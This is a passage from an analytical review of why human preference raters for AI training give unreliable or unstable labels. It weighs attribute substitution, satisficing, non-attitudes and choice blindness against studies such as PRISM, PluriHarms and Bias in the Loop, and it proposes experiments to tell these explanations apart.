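Raters may follow a cue because they value it in itself. A numbered list is easier to use while cooking or repairing something, so choosing it can be a considered judgment about helpfulness. To test this, a researcher could ask some raters which response they would prefer to receive and others which is more accurate. If people simply like the formatting, it should affect their preferences but not their judgments of accuracy. If it affects both, taste alone is not enough to explain it. By this test, taste may well explain why raters favored lists in the altered pairs, but it cannot explain why they found fewer factual errors in assertive text.

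A cue can also be a fair sign of quality, so someone who relies on it may be reasoning well, as when people use team strength to predict basketball results. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, separated the cue from quality in an experiment. Participants saw a question with a language model's answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. The researchers varied how confident the wording was and whether the explanation was long, short or missing, balancing these styles across questions.

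Participants gave higher probabilities when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, where guessing would give 50%.

Participants may have been reasonable to rely on length, because they could not learn in this experiment that it was uninformative. Trusting confident wording can even be a good policy. When Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Feedback could distinguish treating length as evidence from substitution. A rater who treats length as evidence should rely on it less after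 learning that longer answers are no more likely to be correct. But a rater who substitutes is unaware of using length, so they should go on feeling that the longer answer is better.

Raters may also be unable to judge the target at all. When participants in the same study answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, with the model's answer in view, they were right about as often as the model (51% compared with 52% for one of the models). When they overruled the model, they did worse than if they had kept its answer. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at spotting wrong answers. Without knowledge of their own, participants had little except wording and length to go by.

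This last explanation overlaps with substitution, which also requires a target that is hard to access. They differ in whether raters realize what they have done. Raters who know they are guessing should report low confidence and look at a fact-check if one is a click away, while those who have substituted an easier question should feel confident and see no need for it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people who had some help were fairly confident even when wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. That fits substitution better than conscious guessing, although a persuasive but mistaken explanation could also have made them confident.

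Checking could catch some of the errors that raters miss. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI annotators with external checking tools agreed with the correct labels on long factual responses more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue may have made the human annotators less accurate, which would be closer to satisficing than to ignorance.

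### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would use about 200 pairs of factual responses that differ in both accuracy and polish. The researcher would write them so that the less accurate response was usually the more polished, giving a correlation of, say, −.5 between the two attributes. Each pair would then go to three separate groups:

- ordinary preference raters, who choose the more helpful response under guidelines that put accuracy before style
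- similar people, who choose the more polished response and hear nothing about accuracy
- subject experts with reference works and no time limit, who choose the more accurate response.

For each pair, the researcher would calculate the share of each group that chose the first response, then correlate the groups' shares across all pairs. With perfect measurement, the results would be as follows.

| What the preference raters judge | Correlation with polish | Correlation with accuracy |
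|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −.5 | 1 |
| Polish in place of accuracy | 1 | −.5 |
| Both, with equal weight | .5 | .5 |
| Neither, because they all choose at random | 0 | 0 |

Real correlations would be weaker, but the two main predictions are far enough apart to tell apart despite some noise. For example, if helpfulness correlated at .9 with polish, the formula used for Tom W. would put the correlation between helpfulness and accuracy between −.83 and −.07.

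Each pair would need many raters. In the summary study, agreement on the scores given with the article was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of about .46, so a new set of three raters would reproduce less than half of the variation between items. Twenty ratings would raise the reliability to about .85. Each rater would also need to judge enough pairs for the researcher to estimate how much weight that rater gives to polish, because group averages can hide a careful minority.

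Because the correlations alone would not distinguish substitution from satisficing, the researcher could offer half of the preference raters a bonus for accuracy, ask all of them how confident they are, and put an optional fact-check beside each pair of responses. Asking some of them which response is more accurate, instead of more helpful, would show how much of the effect comes from raters liking polished writing.

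No published study appears to have run this experiment with preference raters. Liu and colleagues came close for summaries, but they drew their workers from a single pool and did not choose summaries in which appearance and coverage conflicted. Hosking and colleagues collected most of the necessary data and released it. For the responses they labeled themselves, anyone could calculate whether overall quality correlates more strongly with assertiveness or with accuracy. The answer would be provisional because the researchers who proposed the hypothesis also made the labels, which they describe as not strictly unbiased.

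## Do preference raters satisfice under the conditions that make survey respondents satisfice?

Satisficing theory predicts more shortcuts when a task is hard, when people lack ability or motivation, and when one answer means less work than another. Most of the evidence on annotators comes from simpler tasks than preference rating, such as deciding whether a tweet is hateful or whether a number in a table is right. These tasks often have a correct answer, which makes carelessness easier to detect. But their items are much shorter than a pair of AI responses, so annotators have less reason to skim.

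### Position on the screen

Survey respondents who read a list of options tend to favor the early ones. The closest equivalent for a preference rater is favoring the response on the left, but satisficing theory makes a less definite prediction here because a response can run to hundreds of words, while a survey option is usually only a few. A tired rater might settle for the first response because it seems good enough, or choose the second because it is fresher in memory. If both habits were equally common, the ratings would show no overall preference for either position.

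Published figures on how often preference raters choose each side are hard to find, although any developer who randomizes the sides could calculate them. Careful raters should choose the left about half the time. With 25 judgments, roughly the average in NVIDIA's data, a rater would have to pick the same side at least 18 times for the imbalance to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A rater with an underlying 60% chance of choosing the left would reach that threshold only about 15% of the time. With 2,000 judgments per rater, even a 55% preference for one side would almost always be significant. The prolific workers in Anthropic's project would therefore make a much better test than NVIDIA's larger but less active workforce.

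### Influence of the previous item

Annotators' labels also depend on what they have just labeled. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn reanalyzed several sets of labels from online workers in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017). They tested whether the label for one item predicted the label for the next after accounting for the right answer, so that a run of similar items would not be mistaken for bias.

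In two tasks with yes-or-no answers, workers tended to switch answers from one item to the next. The effect was largest when they judged which of two events had happened first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, someone with a 50% chance of choosing an answer after giving the other one would have about a 36% chance of repeating it. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the chance fell from 50% to about 46%. They may have expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect black after a run of red, or the contrast with the previous item may have changed how they saw each new one.

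When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, their scores moved toward the previous score. Among good workers, when the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next was only 0.03 standard deviations higher. Among workers whom the original researchers had rejected for poor work, the increase was 0.19 standard deviations. The rejected workers' scores also depended much less on the quality of the translation.

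This last difference fits satisficing, because someone who pays little attention to the translation has little besides the previous score on which to base the next one. A worker who gave similar scores for long stretches would also produce this pattern. The switching in the yes-or-no tasks is harder to explain as a way to save effort. It was stronger after Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who gave every item the same label, so it was not confined to the most careless workers.

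Sequence effects can persist after scores are averaged across raters. Everyone who rated a given set of translations saw them in the same order, and the average of 15 workers' scores was still 0.12 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality between the translations that came next. Giving each worker a different order would turn most of the bias into random error.

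The effect on preference raters would probably depend on the format. A rater who expects the better response to switch sides adds random error if the developer randomizes the sides. A rater who scores one response at a time could give a mediocre response a higher score because the previous one was excellent. None of the datasets that Mathur and colleagues examined contained preferences between AI responses.

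### Changes over a session

Survey respondents take more shortcuts toward the end of a long questionnaire. In the doctoral dissertation *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reports a study in which annotators became less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was statistically significant but small.

Suppose an annotator would flag an insulting tweet early in the session but not late. They may be tired and skim past the insult. They may have learned how the guidelines distinguish rudeness from hate speech, in which case the later label is better. Or they may have seen much worse tweets since, so this one seems mild. All three would lead to fewer flags later in the session, and Eckman and colleagues point out that the study was not designed to distinguish between them.

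Tweets with known labels would help distinguish fatigue, learning and contrast. Fatigue should make annotators less accurate until they take a break, while learning should make them more accurate, and that improvement should last through a break. Contrast should depend on which tweets came before, regardless of how long the annotator had been working. As some initial evidence for contrast, Beck reports that annotators in an earlier experiment rated the same tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one.

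Learning explains the translation ratings better than fatigue does. Each worker rated a set of 100 items, and Mathur and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds. Among good workers, the influence of the previous score fell from 0.044 to 0.032 to 0.015, perhaps because they were getting used to the scale. Among rejected workers it went from 0.179 to 0.173 to 0.225, with no clear trend. If workers who care about the task improve while others stay careless, an average over all workers could hide both patterns.

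The strongest case for fatigue comes from a sentiment-labeling project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, in seven batches over roughly ten weeks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last. The students, especially two of them, also began to repeat the same label in a row more often. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in a training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling without much thought.

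The runs are weaker evidence than they seem. In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with these proportions appeared in random order, a perfectly careful annotator would produce runs averaging

1 / (1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²) ≈ 1.6

Runs of 1.7 to 1.9 are only a little longer, and annotators working just as carefully could produce them if 60% of the tweets in a batch were neutral.

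Agreement may also have fallen because the students stopped comparing notes. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time they labeled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labeled it within a minute, but 65 when they were more than a day apart. Later batches were more spread out, partly because they overlapped with deadlines and the end of the semester. These competing demands on the students' time could have reduced their motivation, as satisficing theory would predict. However, 98 is remarkably high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral was often unclear. The students were supposed to work independently, but if they sometimes sat together and compared notes, agreement would have fallen when they stopped, even if they were as careful as before.

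The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but this doesn't settle whether the raters were satisficing. The largest drop came early, while agreement was still high, so practice would explain it at least as well as carelessness.

There seem to be no comparable studies of preference raters, and the records needed for one are often missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets usually lack information about workload, breaks and time on task. Timestamps are often available, but rater IDs are less reliably available, and a researcher needs both to work out how long each rater had been working. They add that most public evidence about strain among annotators concerns content moderation and safety labeling, which expose people to disturbing material that an ordinary comparison of two answers may not contain.

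### Accepting a suggested label

Some projects show annotators a label suggested by an AI system and ask whether it is right. Annotators who want to save effort can accept the suggestion, especially if rejecting it means more work. Survey researchers call a similar habit motivated misreporting. If each "yes" to a question such as "Do you own a car?" leads to several follow-up questions, some respondents learn to answer "no".

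Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether annotators behave in the same way. They asked 2,784 US residents to check ten figures on greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen attributed the figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control which were wrong. They randomly varied three conditions:

- whether a participant who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one
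- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. A participant who accepted every figure would have scored 43%, and one who rejected every figure 57%.

As predicted, participants who had to do the extra work of entering the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to click "incorrect". They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference was not significant in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

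This looks like motivated misreporting, but some of the change may have come from more careful checking. To enter the correct figure, a participant first has to find it in the table, and may then discover that the suggestion was right. That would explain the drop in mistaken rejections, but not the additional errors that participants accepted. An earlier version of the paper, in Beck's dissertation, mentions that participants took longer when they had to supply corrections, but some of that time must have gone into typing. A study could separate the two explanations by having participants copy the figure from the table whichever answer they gave, so that neither answer saved work.

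About 1,200 participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. According to the dissertation, those with more favorable attitudes had about 38% higher odds of accepting a wrong figure than those with less favorable ones. A person who trusts the system may accept its figure without feeling that they have skipped anything. By contrast, seeing three right or three wrong figures at the start made no meaningful difference to later answers.

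The experiment had no group that read the tables without a suggestion, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. A related survey finding makes some effect plausible. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which respondents who saw their answer from a previous survey tended to say it still applied instead of updating it.

Preference raters do not usually see a suggested label, but some of their options can involve less work than others. NVIDIA's raters had to justify their choice whichever response they preferred, so choosing one over the other saved no work. If a project asked for a justification only when a rater chose "much better", raters would have a reason to choose "slightly better" instead. The reward model would then be trained on smaller differences than the raters perceived.

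### Difficulty, ability and motivation

The same experiment shows how strongly accuracy can depend on the item. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typing error and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. On one table the suggested figure was right, but recognizing this required specialist knowledge, and 79% of participants rejected it, so they were not simply accepting whatever was offered.

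Difficulty clearly led to mistakes, but the mistakes don't show that participants took the shortcuts the theory predicts, since a person who does not know the rules can work hard and still be wrong. Participants did not seem to give up on difficult tables. Leaving aside the two with the lowest accuracy, they spent slightly longer on tables that more people got wrong.

In the Setswana project, agreement was 77 for the shortest tweets and 73 for the longest, a very small difference in the predicted direction. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that difficulty was not the main cause of disagreement. However, their longest category began at 16 tokens, still far shorter than a typical pair of AI responses, so the result is a weak test of what happens when a rater has to read several extra paragraphs.

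Evidence on ability is similarly hard to interpret. Beck reports that in a hate speech study, annotators living in the United States whose first language was not English flagged significantly fewer tweets. They may have missed slang or sarcasm despite reading carefully, or read less carefully because reading took them more effort. In a task of sorting occupations into categories, experts and laypeople reached similar levels of agreement. Ability can also be difficult to establish. When a screening survey admitted only parents of autistic children, about twice as many people claimed to have an autistic child as when the task was open to everyone. A developer who recruits specialists by asking about their background may face the same problem.

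The researchers who rated responses in SciArena relied less on length than the general users in Search Arena did. This fits the satisficing prediction that more able people take fewer shortcuts, but it fits attribute substitution equally well.

The evidence on motivation is mixed. The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* did not improve accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been trying their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach. It was a 10% chance of winning £0.75, worth 7.5 pence on average, or less than 4% of the basic pay. The study therefore doesn't show whether a stronger incentive would improve accuracy.

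The timing data suggest that some participants were not trying their best. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy overall, but in the dissertation's regression the fastest quarter of participants did worse than the other three quarters, which performed about equally well. The gap is roughly six percentage points at these levels of accuracy. A rushed minority would produce this pattern, because spending more time would help only the people who were rushing. But participants chose their own pace, so the fastest quarter may also have differed in other ways, such as language skills or experience with tables.

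According to Beck's review, multiple studies of other labeling tasks find that higher pay attracts more work without necessarily improving its quality, while performance bonuses helped in one study but not in several others. Chandler and Kapelner told some workers that their labels would help medical research, told others that the labels would be thrown away, and told the rest nothing. Beck reports that a sense of purpose was associated with more participation, more labels and better data. Because purpose also affected who took part, the gain in quality may come partly from attracting different people.

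Krosnick's ratio also implies that difficulty should matter most when motivation is low. The one relevant result in the dissertation's regressions goes the other way. Among participants whose first three figures were right, having to supply a correction would have lowered a 50% rejection rate to about 46% without the bonus and 41% with it. The drop should have been smaller with the bonus, because the bonus should have made people more willing to do the extra work.

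That result is fragile. Among participants whose first three figures were wrong, the requirement would have lowered a 50% rejection rate to about 45% with or without the bonus. The four regressions tested 16 interactions between conditions, so one or two could easily be statistically significant by chance. In the later version of the paper, Beck and colleagues treat the interactions as a robustness check that did not meaningfully change their conclusions. Having to enter a number also makes one answer more laborious without making the question harder, so it is not quite what Krosnick meant by difficulty.

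### Repeated and random answers

Beck describes straightlining as underexplored in annotation. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants gave the same answer to all ten tables. Excluding them did not change the finding that the first three figures had no effect. Beck and colleagues infer from the large differences in accuracy between tables that straightlining was rare. Those differences show that many participants responded to the content, but they do not rule out a careless minority. If 20% of participants had accepted every figure, the other 80% could still have produced large differences between tables.

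Preference raters may also satisfice when they judge one response on several qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspected that an overall bad impression led raters to report factual errors in irrelevant responses, but raters could also have marked several types of error together to save the effort of checking for each.

Identical scores may only mean that the responses were equally good, so a researcher looking for straightlining could compare raters who scored the same responses. If most raters score four responses 5, 2, 4 and 1, someone who gives all four a 5 is either unusually lenient or not distinguishing between them. Testing that rater on responses with obvious faults would show which.

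Random answering is even harder to identify from ordinary preference labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in real preference datasets often exceeds 20%. That much noise could come from 40% of raters choosing at random, but careful raters also disagree on close pairs, so the true share could be far lower. Liu and colleagues note in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference labels normally have no correct answer to check them against. The only indirect evidence comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found that inconsistency favored particular directions, which random choice alone cannot explain.

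### The verdict on each prediction

In the table, "untested" means that there appears to be no published study that tests the prediction with preference raters.

| Prediction | Evidence from other labeling | Preference raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favor one side of the screen | Annotators are influenced by the previous item, which is a different effect | Untested |
| Shortcuts increase during a session | Mixed: fewer tweets flagged and lower agreement over time, but good translation raters improved | Untested |
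| Harder items lead to more shortcuts | Mixed: many more mistakes on hard tables, but little sign of reduced effort | Untested |
| Less able raters take more shortcuts | Mixed: differences by first language, but experts and laypeople sometimes agree equally well | Mixed: researchers relied less on length than general users did, which substitution also predicts |
| Less motivated raters take more shortcuts | Mixed: a small bonus had no effect, but the fastest workers were less accurate | Untested |
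| Difficulty matters most when ability and motivation are low | One fragile result in the opposite direction | Untested |
| Raters avoid answers that bring extra work | Supported, though the effect was small and did not reduce accuracy | Untested |
| Raters repeat the same rating | Little studied | Untested |
| Raters choose at random | Hard to separate from honest disagreement | Untested |

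## When labels are unstable, is the rater taking a shortcut or is there no preference to report?

Attribute substitution and satisficing both assume that the rater could have given a better answer by judging the right attribute or trying harder. But sometimes there may be no better answer. A rater scoring a chatbot's greeting may not care how it says hello but still has to enter a number. That number could change from day to day even if the rater takes no shortcut.

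### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people surveyed about political issues have no real opinion but politely pick an option anyway, almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives typical figures from a 1980 American survey that questioned the same people twice, six months apart. On relations with Russia and on government services, about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

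If everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered at random, only about 29% of people would have had an opinion, since 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.30 ≈ 0.50. Converse's critics replied that nearly everyone has a stable opinion but reports it inaccurately because survey questions are vague. Inaccurate reporting could also produce the 50% figure, so two interviews cannot show which explanation is right. Zaller and Feldman think most people have conflicting ideas about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

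The psychologist Paul Slovic made a similar argument about preferences in general. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. For example, people may choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Constructed preferences can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

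When a rater's labels for tone or political neutrality keep changing, the rater may have no stable preference to report. Ignorance or carelessness is a more likely explanation when the unstable labels are about accuracy.

People can also have settled general views without having settled views on particular responses. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people who had described two years earlier how they wanted AI to behave. When shown their old descriptions, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. That may overstate the stability, since agreeing with one's own words takes little thought. The same people talked to four AI models at a time, then ranked and scored them. Although they gave both judgments within minutes of each other, the model they ranked first was also the one they scored highest only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by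 chance.

### Similar prompts with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to AI models and scored the responses by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

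Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

A rater whose two scores for the same item differ by 15 points may still have a stable view. If their slider position varies around a settled opinion with a standard deviation of 10 points, two scores will differ by 15 points or more about 29% of the time. Ordinary imprecision could explain many of the smaller differences, though not swings from one end of the scale to the other.

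Many of the pairs also differed in ways that could justify different scores. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, raters were scoring responses that were not identical. The paper reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. The 56% figure may come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in the appendix, where the overall rate was 55%. Since PRISM collected up to four responses to each prompt, that pool probably contains many different responses to the same prompt.

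In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of each. Two similar prompts may therefore differ in harmfulness by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. In those four pairs, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases. The researchers' later analysis counts these cases as consistent, but the total of 240 includes them.

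That later analysis gives a lower estimate, with 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, scores differed by more than 30 points on prompts the researchers considered equivalent. In the other 31, the less harmful prompt received a score more than 15 points higher.

The most extreme case involved two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the first request 100 for harm and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a constructed preference that depended on wording. But raters as a group also found the first request more harmful, scoring it 79.6 on average compared with 64.7 for the second. The first request mentioned ignoring alarms, while the second mentioned maximizing power output. People who know little about reactors may have judged how alarming each request sounded instead of how dangerous it was.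 That would be attribute substitution, which cannot be distinguished from a preference constructed on the spot using these data.

Another pair was about reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws. Almost as many raters gave scores more than 30 points apart as for the reactor pair (22% versus 24%), but the averages were nearly equal (48.2 and 49.3). The individual differences largely cancelled out, so they would do less damage to a reward model than a reaction to alarming wording that many raters share.

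### The 44 repeated items

The PRISM data also include 44 cases in which someone scored identical responses from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person typed "Hello" and scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors, and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

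The researchers made these classifications themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. This method made it almost inevitable that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges would be classified as non-attitudes. It also led the researchers to explain similar behavior in different ways. They concluded that a rater who gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt had probably not read it on one occasion, but that a rater who gave 89 and 15 to a correct answer about burying a geocache had no real preference. Failing to read the response could explain both pairs of scores.

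Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also note that the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels, because the sample includes only inconsistent ratings. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of those 44 cases.

Some of the repeated ratings may have been made at the same time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. One of the 44 cases, a reply to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing, received scores of 100 and 50 and is unlikely to have appeared word for word in two conversations. If both copies were on the same screen, the different scores are no evidence that the rater's view changed over time. The rater may have moved one slider further to mark a favorite,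 or not noticed that the replies were identical.

The three scores for the greeting must have come from at least two turns, because no turn showed more than two responses from the same model. The greeting would have appeared beside other replies, which could have made it look better or worse.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on a prompt. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater:

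inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

The paper splits the raters at the median level of inconsistency. It reports that removing the more inconsistent half changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts the average score by 13.2 points.

The details suggest smaller effects than the 18.6% and 13.2 points. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether a majority scored each prompt above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the result on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves' average scores, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

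The ratio also compares scores for different prompts, so it doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. A careful rater should score a mild question about child safety differently from a request for help with abuse. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt about children has no variance within that theme and therefore gets the best possible ratio. The filter would favor keeping that rater, who is substituting the topic for the harmfulness of the request.

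Raters with lower ratios tended to give higher harm scores (the correlation was −.65), which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The scale's upper limit may explain part of this correlation. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts in a theme at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter rater would add 30 points to each but has to stop at 100, giving 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance falls from 200 to 64, although the raters differ only in strictness.

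Dividing by the variance of a rater's other scores only partly corrects for this. If the lenient rater scores five milder prompts from 0 to 40, and the strict rater scores them from 30 to 70, the ratios for the first theme are about 0.27 and 0.12, so the strict rater looks more than twice as consistent. The effect would reverse in themes with mostly mild prompts, so its overall size is unclear.

The changed verdicts may therefore show only that the filter removed lenient raters. PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts, where a small shift in the average can change the majority. Removing lenient raters regardless of their consistency and counting the changed verdicts would help test this. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would lead to a better reward model.

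### Could it just be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. They add that inconsistency depended on the wording and content of the prompts, whereas random clicking should affect all content equally.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that raters were not reading at all, although the paper gives no figures for the attentive group. It is less convincing against weak satisficing. A rater can read closely enough to pass an attention check and still judge a prompt by a first impression of how harmful it sounds. Satisficing theory also predicts that shortcuts depend on content, because people take more of them on difficult questions.

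The researchers also found that age, education, politics, personality measures and similar traits explained almost nothing about why some people were more inconsistent than others, so a developer could not solve the problem by screening out particular groups. But none of these traits measures how much effort someone put into the task, so the result is only weak evidence against satisficing.

### When someone swaps the choice

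Wu tested whether raters would notice if their choice was secretly swapped. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed them a response, presented it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why it was better. In four cases per person, it was the response they had rejected. Participants pointed this out in 18 of the 200 swapped cases, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a well-known 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces, 87% of swaps went undetected.

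In one comparison, the responses explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the response that connected the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and gave a reason that appeared only in that response.

More participants may have noticed the swaps than the 91% figure suggests. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation explicitly mentioned it, but nine participants who never mentioned one described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. The explanation fitted the participant's original choice in 69 cases and the swapped response in 42, and it was too vague to tell in 71. Of the 111 explanations that could be matched to a response, 62% matched the original choice, which suggests that many participants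 remembered something about it.

The page also made swaps hard for participants to catch because it displayed only one response, without its original label, under a heading that described it as their choice. Wu notes that professional labeling platforms often keep both responses in view.

Failing to notice a swap shows that a person remembers or monitors their choice poorly, but it doesn't show how they made it. Someone could check both responses for errors, choose the better one, and then forget which response had which wording. Someone who chose by length, clicked at random or had no preference could miss the swap too. Wu did not ask participants to compare the same pair again, so the experiment doesn't measure whether their choices were stable. It also doesn't imply that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong, since developers do not normally swap responses after a choice.

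The participants' original choices agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many choices may therefore have had little basis, although some pairs were probably close and the existing labels also contain errors. The Lucifer example suggests that people can convincingly justify a choice they did not make. If so, a good written justification gives developers only weak evidence that a rater judged carefully.

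### What a repeated label can reveal

A researcher can learn more by asking the same rater to label a pair again, especially after changing something that should not affect the label. The table lists what each account predicts when the two responses are not close in quality.

| How the rater chooses | Same pair again | Responses switch sides | Formatting changes but content doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
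| Careful judgment of a settled preference | Same response | Same response | Same response, unless the rater values formatting |
| No preference, so chooses at random | Often a different response | Often a different response | Often a different response |
| Constructs a preference on the spot | Same response if the same considerations come to mind | Same response if the same considerations come to mind | May change |
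| Substitutes formatting for helpfulness | Same response | Same response | Follows the formatting |
| Satisfices by picking one side | Same response | Other response | Same response |
| Satisfices by choosing at random | Often a different response | Often a different response | Often a different response |

A rater with no preference and a rater who chooses at random to save effort produce the same pattern of unstable labels. To tell them apart, a researcher could offer a reward for careful work, which should make a satisficer who has a preference more consistent. A rater without a preference would still have none to report, though the extra thought might lead them to construct one.

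Constructed preferences and substitution are also hard to tell apart, because both can produce labels that change with the presentation. The rater's reaction to a conflict may help distinguish them. A rater who judged accuracy by formatting should accept that the label was wrong after seeing a factual error. But a rater who prefers the warmer response when thinking about tone and the fuller one when thinking about detail could reasonably defend both labels.

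PRISM-X provides some evidence on choosing by position, since it randomized the positions of the four models. People gave the top rank to the model in the last position 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The result would be the same if about 5% of the rankings had put the last position on top because of its position and the rest had ignored position. More people could have been choosing by position if some of them favored other positions.

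A rater who consistently substitutes one cue passes all of these checks unless the cue changes. Someone who always picks the longer response will still pick it a week later, after the responses switch sides, and when the question is reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: a rater who always interprets "helpful" in an unusual way will look reliable even though their labels measure something other than what the developer intended.

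Selecting raters for consistency could therefore make substitution more common among the raters who remain. In the earlier example, careful raters repeat their choice 61% of the time, while those who substitute polish repeat theirs 79% of the time. Suppose a developer retests 60 careful raters and 40 substituters on one such pair and drops everyone who changes their answer. About 37 careful raters and 32 substituters remain, so the substituters' share rises from 40% to 46%.

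## Which changes to the question and the screen carry over from surveys?

Survey methodologists respond to poor answers more often by changing the question or how it appears on the screen than by dropping inconsistent respondents. Some of these changes make answering easier, which should reduce satisficing, and others draw attention to the target attribute, which should reduce substitution. Labeling researchers have tested a few of them, mostly on short texts.

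### One judgment per screen

A survey can ask people to tick every option that applies, or to answer yes or no to each option in turn. Eckman and colleagues report that the yes-or-no version collects better data because it makes people consider each option. With a tick-all list, people tend to pick one or two reasonable options, and eye-tracking studies have found that they don't read the whole list. However, the yes-or-no version can encourage acquiescence.

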